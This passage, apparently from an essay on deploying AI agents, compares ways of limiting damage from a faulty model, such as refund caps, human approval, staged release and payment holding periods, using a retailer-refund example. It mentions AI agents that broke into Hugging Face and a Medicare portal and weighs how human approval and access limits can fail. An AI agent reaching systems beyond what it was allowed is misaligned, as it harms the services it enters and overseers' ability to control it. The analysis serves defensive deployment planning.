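An internal research agent, the kind the sketch describes, is probably the easiest place to do so, because the company controls the servers and can keep all the records. But the agents that got into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were also running inside OpenAI, so controlling the servers evidently doesn't keep ρ small if the agents can reach the internet. The assumption is harmless as a research device, but once a company relies on it, someone has to check whether it is true.

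### Shortening the lag or limiting the damage

The retailer's refund system can be used to compare the practical options. At the start, $600 million is at risk over a 30-day lag.

| Change | At risk in the first 30 days | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the lag to 15 days | $300 million | Less time for testing |
| Cap refunds at $10 | $300 million | Staff have to handle the larger refunds |
| Give the new model 1% of refunds for 30 days | $6 million | The old model's mistakes continue for another month |
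| Have people approve each refund | Still up to $600 million | Staff time |

Approval steps look weak in this table because ρ is a maximum, and a tired employee can approve the worst refund as easily as any other. But they do reduce the expected loss. If staff were no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, a quirk that would have cost the retailer $600,000 over 30 days would cost about $518,000. Shortening the lag to 26 days would save about as much.

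Approvals might work much better if people had fewer to review. If an agent makes a million tool calls a day and 0.8% are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, staff would have 8,000 to check. At a minute each, that is about 133 hours a day, or 17 people working full time. Checking only the irreversible calls requires software that can identify them before they happen, and that software could miss some, as the theft in 100 steps shows.

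A hard limit on access is more dependable because it doesn't rely on anyone's attention. OpenAI's switch to stored web pages during training and Anthropic's restriction on which addresses its agents can open are both limits of this kind. But such limits make agents less useful. An agent that can't reach the live web can't book a train, and customers pay for agents largely because of what they can reach.

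Staged release lowers v but doesn't change ρ. A new model given 1% of refunds would decide 300,000 cases in 30 days, and a fault that affects one refund in 100,000 would appear about three times, though someone would still have to recognise it. Staging also delays good corrections. If the new model would avoid 15,000 mistakes a day, the retailer makes about 446,000 extra mistakes during the month. Staging is reasonable when the new model might have a serious unknown fault, but it is a bad choice when the old model's fault is serious and already known.

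A holding period can make a harmful action reversible. If the payment program waits three days before it sends a refund, and staff usually detect fraud within two, they can cancel most of the bad refunds. This lowers ρ sharply without any change to the model. It works only when the wait is longer than the time people need to notice the problem, and a business could not realistically hold payments for the 54 days that OpenAI took to find the Medicare break-in.

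Only Google can shorten the time before Neon's weights change, but the shop can set a refund cap or a holding period the same afternoon, whether it uses Neon, a pinned version of GPT-5 or its own copy of K2.5.
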